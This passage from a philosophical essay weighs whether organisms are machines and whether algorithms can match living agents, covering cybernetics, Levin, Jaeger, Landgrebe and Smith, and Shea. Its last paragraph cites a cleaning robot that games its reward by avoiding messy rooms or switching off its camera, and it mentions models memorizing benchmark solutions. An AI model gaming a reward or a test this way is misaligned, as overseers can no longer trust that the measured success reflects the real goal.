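The reading head also helps explain Soto and Sonnenschein's claim that cells have no split between hardware and software. In an ordinary computer, the chip stays the same while the program runs, and a user can copy the program to another chip. Biologists often call DNA the cell's program, but DNA does nothing until proteins read it, and the cell makes those proteins by reading DNA. Proteins also copy and repair the DNA. So the supposed program helps to produce the equipment that reads it, and that equipment changes as the cell grows.

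That arrangement disappears when a programmer simulates a cell. An enzyme in a real cell speeds up a reaction, but a simulated enzyme is a set of numbers, and the processor carries out every step. Mossio and colleagues, following Rosen, describe this as turning the hardware of the original into material for the simulator.

Some philosophers deny that computing is ever a plain physical fact. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) argues that a physical system computes something only relative to an observer's choices about what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to interpret it. The argument is directed at theories of consciousness, including recent ones that treat computation as a real property of organized mechanisms such as brains. If the paper is right, "the cell runs a program" and "the laptop runs a program" are both only descriptions that somebody has found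 useful, so the argument is a poor way to tell cells from laptops. The laptop differs in that engineers chose the interpretation in advance and built the chip to fit it.

The software agent that repairs the shop's tax calculation has a real and convenient split between program and hardware, so the company can run the same network file on a thousand servers. Nobody can duplicate a bacterium by sending a copy of its genome to another building, because the copy needs a living cell to read it. This is a good reason to doubt that a genome is the whole of an organism in the way a file can be the whole of a program, but it is little evidence about whether a system with that split can find the bug.

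### Where the modern idea of a goal came from

Scientists took much of their modern vocabulary for goals from research on machines, though critics of the machine model tend to treat goals as the thing machines lack. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth grew out of that work. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

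Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward some final condition. They argued that only some machines qualify. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement has no final condition, and a gun can fire at random. They called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". It works by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the next correction. They also distinguished predictive feedback, as when a cat runs toward where the mouse will be, from non-predictive feedback, as when an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to.

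Comparing living things with machines also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is to control feedback in purposeful movement. If a machine overshoots its target and then overcorrects, it swings more and more widely and misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

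Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification puts the bacterium, the thermostat and the software agent together because feedback guides all three. But this likeness comes partly from their method, since they chose to look only at inputs and outputs and not at internal organization. They acknowledged that studying how organisms and machines work inside would reveal deep differences.

They took the idea of purpose partly from living things. They began with voluntary action, pointing out that a person who picks up a glass chooses a purpose and doesn't command particular muscles to contract. They also drew on physiology. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, Rosenblueth had been the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, who introduced the term "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. Feedback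 is therefore partly a physiological idea that engineers came to share.

Nicholson objects that cybernetics confuses purpose with behaviour. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that appeared to eat grain and digest it. After his death, investigators found that the grain never reached the other end and that an operator had loaded the droppings beforehand, so the duck had imitated digestion without digesting anything. As a simple test, Nicholson proposes asking whether a system still exists after someone switches it off. A thermostat does, but an organism can't be switched off without falling apart, so only the organism's activity is directed at its own preservation.

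The test works well for most cases, though frozen embryos are a difficult one because their metabolism stops and can later restart. Pickering, in an essay on agency, is unpersuaded for another reason. He thinks it is a strain to deny that thermostats have intrinsic purposes, or that the homeostat does, a device the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948. When disturbed, the homeostat changed its own circuits at random until its currents settled. Nicholson quotes the retort that the homeostat tried its 390,625 combinations only because Ashby wanted it to.

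The two sides use "intrinsic" differently. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a purpose is intrinsic if the pursuit of a goal is built into how the thing operates. For Nicholson, the thing itself must also benefit. A torpedo passes the first test but fails the second, because it reaches its goal by blowing itself up. Yet the male *Antechinus*, which mates until it dies, also fits the second test badly. Pickering finds it harder to contest Nicholson's claim that organisms organize themselves far from thermodynamic equilibrium and machines don't. But he mentions a possible exception, the metal threads that two cyberneticians grew by electrolysis around 1960, which formed and re-formed themselves while current flowed.

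### Purpose without a designer

An account of purpose can avoid machines in its definition, in its explanations, or in both. Avoiding them in the definition is easier than it looks. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, observes that scholars have long framed the purposes of living things through a comparison with artifacts, which get their purposes from outside. Nicholson, for example, explains "intrinsic" purpose by contrast with a tool. Evolutionary accounts often keep the comparison and put natural selection in the designer's place. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* contrasts this emphasis on design with an older emphasis on an organism's activity, its capacity to develop, adapt and maintain itself. Closure of constraints belongs to that older tradition and can define purpose without mentioning machines or designers, even if it has trouble with goals unrelated to survival.

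It is much harder to explain, without borrowing from engineering, how organisms reach their goals. Physiologists explain steady body temperature and blood sugar by feedback. Systems biologists model cells with control theory and with notations that computer scientists invented for processes running side by side. Gabrielli recounts in *The Moore's Law of Synthetic Gene Circuits* that biologists now design gene circuits for *E. coli* with computer-aided design software. Nicholson himself says that "regulation", "switch" and "feedback" entered biology through the machine model, and he admits that biology made its greatest empirical progress in the periods when that model dominated.

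He explains this success by arguing that a part of an organism, considered by itself, is like a machine. It doesn't make or repair itself, and it serves the organism's ends rather than its own. Biologists can therefore study a heart or a receptor as a device and learn a great deal. The approach works less well for an early embryo, which has few specialized parts. He recommends keeping the machine model as a research tool but rejecting it as a theory of what organisms are.

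He also wants biologists to drop the machine model when they address the public. When molecular biologists call the bacterial flagellum a machine, advocates of intelligent design reply that machines have designers. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but it has nothing to do with agency.

Nicholson's compromise gives up much of what a strict ban on the machine model would require. If biologists may use feedback and circuits to find out how *E. coli* steers, they will carry those ideas into any comparison between *E. coli* and a robot. Under a strict ban, they could define purpose but say very little about how any organism achieves one.

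### Levin's continuum

Michael Levin thinks both sides have gone wrong. He has a large stake in the question because his laboratory treats cells and tissues as problem-solvers. He places himself in the tradition of Rosen, Maturana and Varela, but in Noema he complains that people who say living things are not machines rarely specify whether they mean the simple devices of the twentieth century, today's very different artifacts, or anything engineers could ever build. "Machine" now covers devices that evolve, construct themselves or don't separate data from hardware. He also asks what his opponents would say about a being that is half human cells and half circuitry, and why trial and error by mutation should be the only way to make minds.

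Levin replaces the two categories with a continuum, which orders systems by what it takes to influence them. A mechanic changes a clock by rewiring it. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can be trained, and a person can be given reasons. For Levin, calling something a machine means proposing a set of tools for dealing with it, and experiments show how well those tools work. Treating a body as a mechanism works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist.

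The first complaint applies less to Nicholson than to many others, because he does define machines, as things that serve outside ends and depend on outside makers. Levin's point still limits what follows from that definition. If an engineer built something that maintained itself for its own sake, Nicholson would not call it a machine, so his thesis does not rule out building such a thing.

A continuum doesn't erase differences either. Midnight is darker than noon, even though dusk has no sharp boundary. Levin more or less accepts this. When he presses them, some opponents fall back on claiming that only the machines built so far are nothing like life. He says he largely agrees, though he expects such claims to become outdated soon. His toolkit view is also limited. With it, we can say that new instructions will redirect the software agent, but we can address whether the agent has anything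 at stake in the repair only by finding an intervention for which that would make a difference.

### The cognitive light cone

The cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo and Levin (2026) turn this outlook into a proposal for AI in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means, a definition which they attribute to William James. For example, a thirsty person might open a refrigerator, ask a waiter or, if stranded on an island, light a fire to attract a ship.

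To compare agents, they use the "cognitive light cone", the size of the largest goals a system can pursue in space, time and other dimensions. A bacterium's cone covers the local concentration of sugar. A human can store and buy sugar to bake a cake, and can also work to stabilize world food prices over the coming century, beyond her own lifetime. The dimensions don't always grow together. For example, a honey bee may navigate over a wide area but look only a little way ahead in time. A goal here is a preferred state, conscious or not, toward which the system corrects itself. This generalizes the cybernetic idea of 1943.

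Pezzulo and Levin's best example of variable means comes from tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* that experimenters grew with eyes on their tails. The nerves from these eyes ran to the spinal cord and didn't connect directly to the brain, but the tadpoles could still use the eyes to learn visual tasks. No mutation or selection had prepared the species for this layout, so each tadpole had to make sense of the odd signals within its own lifetime. Pezzulo and Levin also cite the newts with oversized cells, which Nicholson uses as evidence that the whole governs the parts. They see forming the newts' ducts as a problem that cells solve by whatever mechanism is available. In an extreme case, a single huge cell bends around itself to form the tube.

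They distil five design principles from such cases:

- Organisms are autonomous from the start. They have to find food, keep themselves intact and learn by acting, while engineers usually train a system first and add autonomy later.
- Bodies grow by assembling active components. Cells have goals of their own, and the organism must keep them in line. Cancer is what happens when some cells go back to pursuing survival and reproduction for themselves. Most AI systems run on passive hardware that has no such agenda.
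- Organisms continually rebuild themselves. A genome is closer to a compressed set of prompts than to a finished plan, and each embryo has to interpret it afresh. Many machine-learning systems lose old skills when they learn new ones.
- Organisms exploit physical constraints. The build of a leg does part of the work of walking, and some robots can walk downhill with no active control at all. Mainstream AI makes little use of this.
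- Signals run throughout the body and let goals of the whole direct the parts. When experimenters graft a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb, and cells at its tip become fingers although nothing has injured them. In an artificial neural network, designers mostly fix the connections and the learning rules in advance.

The contrast is broadly fair, though Pezzulo and Levin note that it is narrowing. Self-play and other active learning methods already let systems generate some of their own training, and newer harnesses let models organize more of their own work. Pezzulo and Levin's view of hardware and software is close to Soto and Sonnenschein's. They write that if a machine could keep rebuilding its own sensors and effectors, it would become unclear when its program was still the same, and the result would be hard to evaluate or control.

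Pezzulo and Levin's stronger claim, that biological flexibility remains largely unparalleled in AI, needs evidence that their perspective article doesn't provide. It reports no experiment that puts organisms and machines through the same test. A fair match for the tadpole would be a robot whose camera somebody moved and rewired without retraining it. The light cone also measures the size of a system's goals without showing where they came from. A language-model agent could plan for food prices in the next century only because a user asked it to. Pezzulo and Levin treat autonomy as a separate dimension for this reason, and they want researchers to test whether a system generates its goals or inherits them.

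Levin also has a declared commercial interest, since his laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work in bio-inspired AI not modelled on neurons. This is a reason to look harder at the recommendation that AI developers should turn to life that predates nervous systems for ideas, though it has no bearing on whether the tadpoles can see.

### A fact about organisms or a rule for comparing them

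Whether organisms are machines depends on the definition. If a machine is something people make and maintain for their own ends, then bacteria are not machines, and Levin could agree. If a machine is anything whose workings we can capture with feedback and computation, nobody has shown that organisms fall outside the definition. Rosen's proof was the most serious attempt, and the three programs that write one another are a good answer to it. Good evidence therefore supports the ban under the first definition, but the ban would restrict what engineers could build only under the second, where it is unproven.

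The ban on machine terms is more convincing as a safeguard against circular reasoning. A biologist who says that *E. coli* has a "set point" for sugar is borrowing a term from thermostats, whose settings somebody chooses. Calling the genome a program implies a separate reader. Biologists can keep using both terms, which have helped them discover a great deal, as long as they check these assumptions before comparing the bacterium with a computer. They could ask where each one's parts come from, what happens to it when its activity stops, and how it copes when someone rearranges its sensors. They can answer these questions by observing a tadpole and a robot, without first deciding which of them is a machine.

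The same precaution applies to biological words such as "metabolism". But it is a rule for setting up a comparison and doesn't predict the result, so it puts no limit on what computers can do.

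## Arguments that algorithms cannot do what organisms do

Cells make and repair themselves and current computers don't, but that difference alone doesn't show that there is anything a computer cannot do. Jaeger tries to derive a limit from it in his paper on algorithmic mimicry, published in a journal in February 2024. He compares organisms with algorithms in three respects and concludes that true AGI is extremely unlikely to come from the current kind of AI research.

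He defines an algorithm as any sequence of precisely defined operations that reliably performs a computation. It may run forever, and some of its steps may be chosen at random. Language models and the harness around them are algorithms in this sense.

### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger takes his definition of general intelligence from Herbert Roitblat's 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. It has seven parts:

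- reasoning, especially drawing inferences
- solving problems
- learning
- using common-sense knowledge
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one has learned

He thinks researchers can properly formalize only the first three, and in the case of learning, only the kind that people can state explicitly. His argument that algorithms lack the other four is roughly as follows.

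1. Organisms manufacture themselves. A system that must keep making itself in order to exist has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive.
2. Algorithms don't manufacture themselves. Somebody else supplies their instructions, their data and the function they optimize, so their goals come from outside.
3. Organisms are embodied in a strong sense. Their symbolic side, such as the genetic code, and their physical side build each other, so they deal with their surroundings directly.
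4. Engineers separate software from hardware as far as they can. A program reaches the physical world only through sensors, effectors and data formats that somebody else provides.
5. Organisms therefore live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems are ill-defined. Algorithms live in a small world, where the code and the data define every possible problem in advance.
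6. General intelligence requires working out what the problem is, and an algorithm in a small world can't do that.
7. So no algorithm has general intelligence, however big its model or its training set.

The terms "small world" and "large world" come from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote about them in 1954. Jaeger calls a problem well-defined if it has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of computations that could connect them. Chess is a small world in this sense, although no computer could search all of it. Deciding whether to move abroad is a large-world problem, because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter.

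The first two premises restate the biological criterion for agency, and someone could accept both and still expect algorithms to outperform people at every task. The limit on what machines can do comes from steps 5 and 6.

Step 5 fits a chess program much better than a language-model agent. Jaeger writes that an algorithm has access to its whole world, with nothing hidden. But the software agent that repairs the shop's tax calculation hasn't read most of the shop's code when it starts. Two tests have to fail before it learns that a second part of the code also adds tax, and it can't see the orders that customers will place next week. Jaeger could answer that everything the agent finds arrives as text in a format somebody fixed beforehand. But a human programmer working remotely gets her information in the same format, and that doesn't limit her to a fixed set of problems.

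The point about interfaces also gives the argument little support. A person with a cochlear implant hears through a device that an engineer designed, but she doesn't live in a smaller world because of it.

### The uses of a screwdriver

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives a more detailed argument for step 6. It concerns affordances, the things in a situation that help or hinder an agent in reaching a goal. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use it to open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses indefinite, though not necessarily infinite, meaning that nobody can list them all in advance because they depend on the goals and circumstances of whoever picks the tool up.

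No one can deduce one use of an object from another. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight cannot deduce from this that it can crack coconuts.

Roli and colleagues argue that a program needs a predefined set of objects, properties and permitted operations, which they call its ontology. The program can combine these in new ways but can't add to them. A planning program could work out how to crack a coconut on the block only if somebody had already told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare this with a box of Lego, which allows an enormous number of constructions, all of which follow from how the bricks fit together. Once a child also has sticky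 tape and a cutter, nobody can list all the possible pieces.

In their view, putting the program in a robot makes no difference. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only the engine block to work with. It might bump into the block by chance and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to know that these properties matter and that having pushed the block to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps and the robot gets no sign along the way that it is getting closer, it can succeed only by luck.

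### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be found"

The fact that nobody can list all the new uses doesn't show that algorithms can't find them. A program that looks for something needs a way to generate candidates and a way to recognize a good one, but it doesn't need a list.

Generating candidate uses is easy in principle. Any use that a person can describe in English is a finite string of characters, and a very short program can print every finite string, starting with the shortest. It would eventually print "Crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block." The program is useless in practice because it would take far too long to reach that sentence and couldn't tell it from gibberish. Roli and colleagues could fairly add that a string isn't a use until somebody understands it. But these are all difficulties in recognizing a good idea in a reasonable time, and they aren't caused by the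 lack of a list of uses.

The argument also contains a logical slip. Any fixed list of uses may omit some use, but it doesn't follow that there is a use every program would miss. Roli and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A stronger system can prove that statement, but it leaves another unproved. Roli and colleagues likewise acknowledge that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour that didn't fit, although the process never ends. A program that learns extends its model in this way as it goes along.

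They anticipate this objection and reply that although a learning program may find correlations nobody knew about, its designers chose the variables and the function it optimizes, so the results were implicitly there from the start. They also say that every algorithm works by deduction. That is true only of the program combined with its input, and the input can contain facts the programmer never had. A robot that drops a coconut on an engine block and records what happened has learned something about coconuts. If "implicitly there" covers everything the robot's camera can register and its motors can do, then a person's discoveries were also implicitly there in her eyes and muscles.

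Roli and colleagues also say that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) lists computing a function that no Turing machine can compute as one of two abilities that no machine can have, however intelligent. The standard example of such a function is one that determines, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Nobody has shown that a crow or a person computes such a function when improvising a tool.

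The remaining difficulty is practical, and it is real for a robot that starts with no knowledge. But a language model has learned from an enormous written record of which things are hard and which things break, so it has some idea of where to look. The engine block example is no longer much of a test, since the paper has been on the web since 2022 and is probably in training data.

### Picking out what matters

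*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) is about recognition. Relevance realization means picking out what matters in a situation without first checking everything that might. What matters depends on the organism as much as on its surroundings. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that it has to drill through the water as if it were syrup, while the porpoise has to deal with the flow around its large body.

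Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could fully capture the ability to judge what is relevant. The features that might matter form no definite set, and the ones that do matter have no property in common across situations. Treating relevance as a search problem also leads to a regress. A program can search for relevant features only within set boundaries, but setting them is another problem about relevance, which needs its own search, and so on. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because the agent must recognize what kind of situation it is in before it can pick a rule.

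This is a good argument against a program that has to reason explicitly about what to reason about. AI researchers encountered this difficulty early on and called it the frame problem. But organisms don't have to solve an endless series of problems to escape the regress. *E. coli* never searches for the chemicals worth noticing, because natural selection has left it with receptors for some chemicals and not others. Training similarly shapes how a neural network computes the influence of each word of a bug report on its next step, so the network doesn't run a separate search for what to consider. Whether it picks out the right words has to be tested by experiment.

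Bacteria pose another problem for the theory. Jaeger and colleagues say that every organism can realize relevance, but also that a bacterium gets new models of its world only through natural selection, whereas an animal that learns can revise its own. So the way bacteria frame the world changes only over many generations, never within a single bacterium's life. If that is enough for a bacterium to realize relevance, then many rounds of training ought to be enough for a neural network.

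Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's actions don't come from "the historicity of internal organization". In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant replies that a language model has such a history in the gigabytes of weights it learned in training. The reply is right if the phrase means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean an organization that keeps rebuilding itself, and a network's weights don't repair the chip they run on. It still isn't clear why a system must repair itself to notice the right line of code.

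Their answer is that nothing can matter to a system that needs nothing. This confuses what matters to the agent with what is relevant to its task. The second tax calculation is relevant to the customer's complaint whether or not the agent cares about the shop, and the agent can find it by pursuing a goal that somebody else supplied. An agent may need a goal of its own for anything to matter to it, but it doesn't need one to make the repair.

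Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, but argue that no algorithm will capture the process completely. They call this an incompleteness argument. It does not quantify how much of the process an algorithm can capture, and an incomplete imitation could still find more bugs than any human programmer.

### The coping argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the limits of mathematics, without relying on self-production. They made this case in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) gives the latest version. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems such as organisms, weather and societies only partially.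 Because human intelligence is the product of such a system, they conclude that no program can reproduce it.

They put most weight on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of some quantity X over time, and the right side is its average across all cases. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a process that fails this condition from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going wins about half the time, and a win followed by a loss turns 100 dollars into 150 and then into 90. Her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6)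 ≈ 0.949, so nearly every player eventually goes broke even though the average keeps growing.

The link to machine learning is that training makes a model's average error small on a set of examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, ℓ measures how far its answer to example xᵢ is from the correct answer yᵢ, and n is the number of examples. A low R̂ is good evidence that future errors will be small only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because it keeps producing situations unlike past ones.

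Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee disappears. But a model without a guarantee may still do well, and people have no guarantee either. The gamble is also a poor example of something computers can't handle, since you can work out on a pocket calculator that you shouldn't play. They concede that such a simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems. Much then depends on how people cope with such processes. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond to them adequately without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is.

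Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs the reasoning as what he calls the coping argument. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. There are complex systems that nobody can adequately and synoptically model on a computer.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we adequately and synoptically model some of those systems, namely the ones around us.
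4. Therefore our brains are not computers.

A model is "adequate" if its errors are too small to matter for the task, and "synoptic" if somebody could use it to engineer the system or emulate its behaviour. Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, grants premise 1 for the sake of argument and challenges premises 2 and 3. He thinks "cope" changes meaning between them.

If coping means doing as well as we would if we had such models, premise 2 is false. We can't predict whether it will rain on our street at three o'clock a month from now, so we pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and people accidentally alienate their friends. If coping means only getting by as well as we do now, premise 3 is unsupported, because we get by with rules of thumb that computers can also run.

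The reply works, though it doesn't show that brains are computers, and Simon doesn't say it does. To rescue the argument, someone would have to name something that people do reliably in a complex environment and that no rule of thumb, however elaborate, could explain. Landgrebe and Smith's general appeal to new situations doesn't do that, since people handle some new situations well and others very badly.

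A companion argument is that the brain is too complex for anyone to emulate. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares emulating the brain to forecasting the weather, which is only a partial emulation. The paper argues that we will never have the equations for the brain, or the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. It does not claim that the brain breaks the laws of physics, or even that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew the equations.

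Simon replies that predicting one particular brain and building something intelligent are different tasks. Forecasters can't predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can produce a model hurricane that behaves like a real one. He also mentions the SP-1200, a 1980s sampler that people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce the tiny irregularities of a human drummer. The developers of language models had no equations for a brain. They trained networks on what people had written, so they didn't have to measure 10²⁶ particles.

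### The agents we know and the agents there could be

All these arguments start from living agents and end with requirements for any other agent. Meincke (2018) objects to this inference in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*. She accepts that agency in organisms comes from their biological autonomy, and that existing robots differ from organisms in important ways. Some defenders of this view go further and claim that robots can never be agents because agency requires metabolism. Meincke answers that neither evidence nor the concept of agency justifies inferring what agency could be from agency as we know it. By the same reasoning, someone who had seen only birds, bats and insects fly might have concluded that powered flight requires muscle.

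The biologists have a partial answer, because closure of constraints explains how a cell comes to have a standard of its own. That explanation is a better basis for their view than generalizing from known agents. But it covers only one way of having a standard, and the definition of agency that many of these writers use, from Barandiaran and colleagues, doesn't require life.

A more common answer is that simulating a process is not the same as having it. Jaeger grants that programmers have simulated self-production in cellular automata. But he points out that an algorithm spends no energy on continuing to exist. You can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will run as well as before.

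This answer is right about metabolism. A simulated stomach digests nothing, and a simulated cell doesn't stay alive by eating simulated sugar. But a simulation of somebody adding up a bill gives the correct total, and a program that imitates a chess player well enough wins real games. Finding a bug is like the addition, because the repaired shop charges the right tax whatever was going on inside the agent. The objection about simulation also doesn't refute Meincke's point, because she is writing about physical robots, which can run out of power and break.

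*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) describes what an agent without metabolism might be. It proposes building robots whose patterns of sensing and moving keep themselves going, as a person's habit of drinking coffee in the morning does. Whatever maintained such a pattern would then be good for the robot by the robot's own standard. The paper suggests modelling this with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which organisms keep themselves within the states they expect to be in, and cites a simulated bacterium that learned to swim along a chemical gradient. It also reports the objection that the mathematics assumes symmetrical influence between agent and environment, which would rule out the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require. It notes that some of the formal models it calls for don't exist yet. There is therefore at least one proposed alternative to metabolism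 as a basis for agency, but nobody has shown that it works.

### The predictions and the record

Computer scientists have often been wrong about what machines will never do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* cites earlier claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go. These mistakes are a reason to check what a new argument of this kind predicts, though they don't refute it.

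Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, predicted that for mathematical reasons no one could program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine-learning models could not be extended to cope with it. In 2026 people hold long conversations with language models on almost any subject. One could still deny that these models have mastered dialogue in its "full generality", but few people could claim to meet that standard either.

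In their 2026 paper, dated October 9, Landgrebe and Smith make a sharper prediction that properly designed tests will show that machines can't cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities.

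No training set could have contained that proof, because nobody had proved the result before. Its individual steps surely resemble mathematics that Claude had already seen, as Landgrebe and Smith might point out, but the steps of every human proof also resemble mathematics its author had already seen. If a sequence is new only when all its parts are new, then people don't cope with new sequences either.

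The proof is also awkward for Roli and colleagues' claim that discovery in mathematics is not entirely an algorithmic search. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, on stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, and added that the insight itself is not algorithmic. They can point out that a human was involved this time too. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Some of the insights may have been his, but crediting him with all of them doesn't fit well with his own account.

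Software is a less clear-cut case because customers' requests are often vague. The best agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a professional a day or more. Landgrebe and Smith distrust the scores behind such claims, and they have good evidence about one well-known test, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

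Memorized solutions make a model look better than it is, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which makes it look worse. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the drop reflects harder tasks. They also say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully, and that bad benchmarks don't prove the ability is absent. Memorization can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

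### Small worlds, mimicry and what would count against them

Jaeger could give a better answer than Landgrebe and Smith. He said in advance that algorithms beat people at well-defined tasks that people find hard, such as intricate mathematical proofs with many steps. Proving the Riemann hypothesis fits that description, because Riemann had stated what was to be proved, Lean's rules determine which steps are valid, and a computer can check the result. On this view, the proof is a spectacular success in a small world but is not evidence of what algorithms can do in large ones.

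This defence creates a problem for Jaeger, who is also one of the three scientists who wrote that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic. If finding a great proof means stepping outside a formal frame, then a program has helped to do so. If it doesn't, then some of the most admired creative work people have done takes place in a small world, and being confined to one is less of a handicap than it seemed. He could say that real creativity lies in inventing new concepts and choosing which questions to ask, but that is a narrower claim.

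The same problem comes up with software. If any task done on a computer counts as a small-world task because every possible state of a computer is digital, then programmers and most accountants and translators also work in a small world, and the supposed limit does not rule out machines doing their jobs. For the distinction to be useful as a prediction, tasks must be classified before a machine attempts them. Jaeger's own definition would work for this. A request with no stated target and no agreed set of possible solutions belongs to the large world, and it should stay in that category after an agent has dealt with it.

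"Mimicry" is harder to test. Roli and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation, and that their argument may then have no practical importance. They defend it by saying that their account of organisms explains more than rival accounts, including how living things maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the account as biology. But if an imitation can match the real thing in every observable way, calling a machine a mimic gives no basis for predicting what it will fail to do. Jaeger can't use the word in this sense and also predict that algorithms will do worse than people in ill-defined situations.

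The prediction about ill-defined situations is falsifiable, which is a strength. An experimenter could make unique objects whose properties no text describes, then give a robot a goal that it can reach only by using several of them in ways nobody intended. Roli and colleagues expect the robot to succeed only by luck. If robots regularly did much better than chance, with new objects each time, the claim that only organisms can exploit new affordances would be false. If they kept failing while their performance on familiar objects improved, that would be the best evidence so far that the limit is real.

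The ability to choose problems needs a different experiment. In the July 2026 interview on Brain Inspired, Jaeger treats judging which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't test this, because people had been saying for more than 160 years that it was worth proving. A fairer trial would give an agent the shop's records but no question. The shop's staff could then judge the problems it raised, mixed with problems that experienced employees had found, without knowing which were which. If the agent's list turned out as useful as the employees', Jaeger could still say that those problems matter to the shop and not to the agent, but that would be a claim about whose purposes the agent serves rather than what it can do.

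## Whether a machine can have purposes of its own

The software agent repairs the shop's tax calculation because a user asked it to, whereas nobody asked the bacterium to swim toward sugar. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) considers this the critical difference between AI agents and living ones in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper from the journal *Mind & Language*. He grants that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which only cause things to happen. But he argues that somebody imposed those purposes on present AI agents, and that so far only living things have purposes of their own.

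Shea says this remains true when an AI system pursues a goal its makers didn't want. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) gives a standard example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its sensors register no mess. The robot may learn to avoid looking at messy rooms, or to switch off its camera. Its designers wanted clean floors, so for them this is a failure, but the robot is still pursuing the reward they chose.

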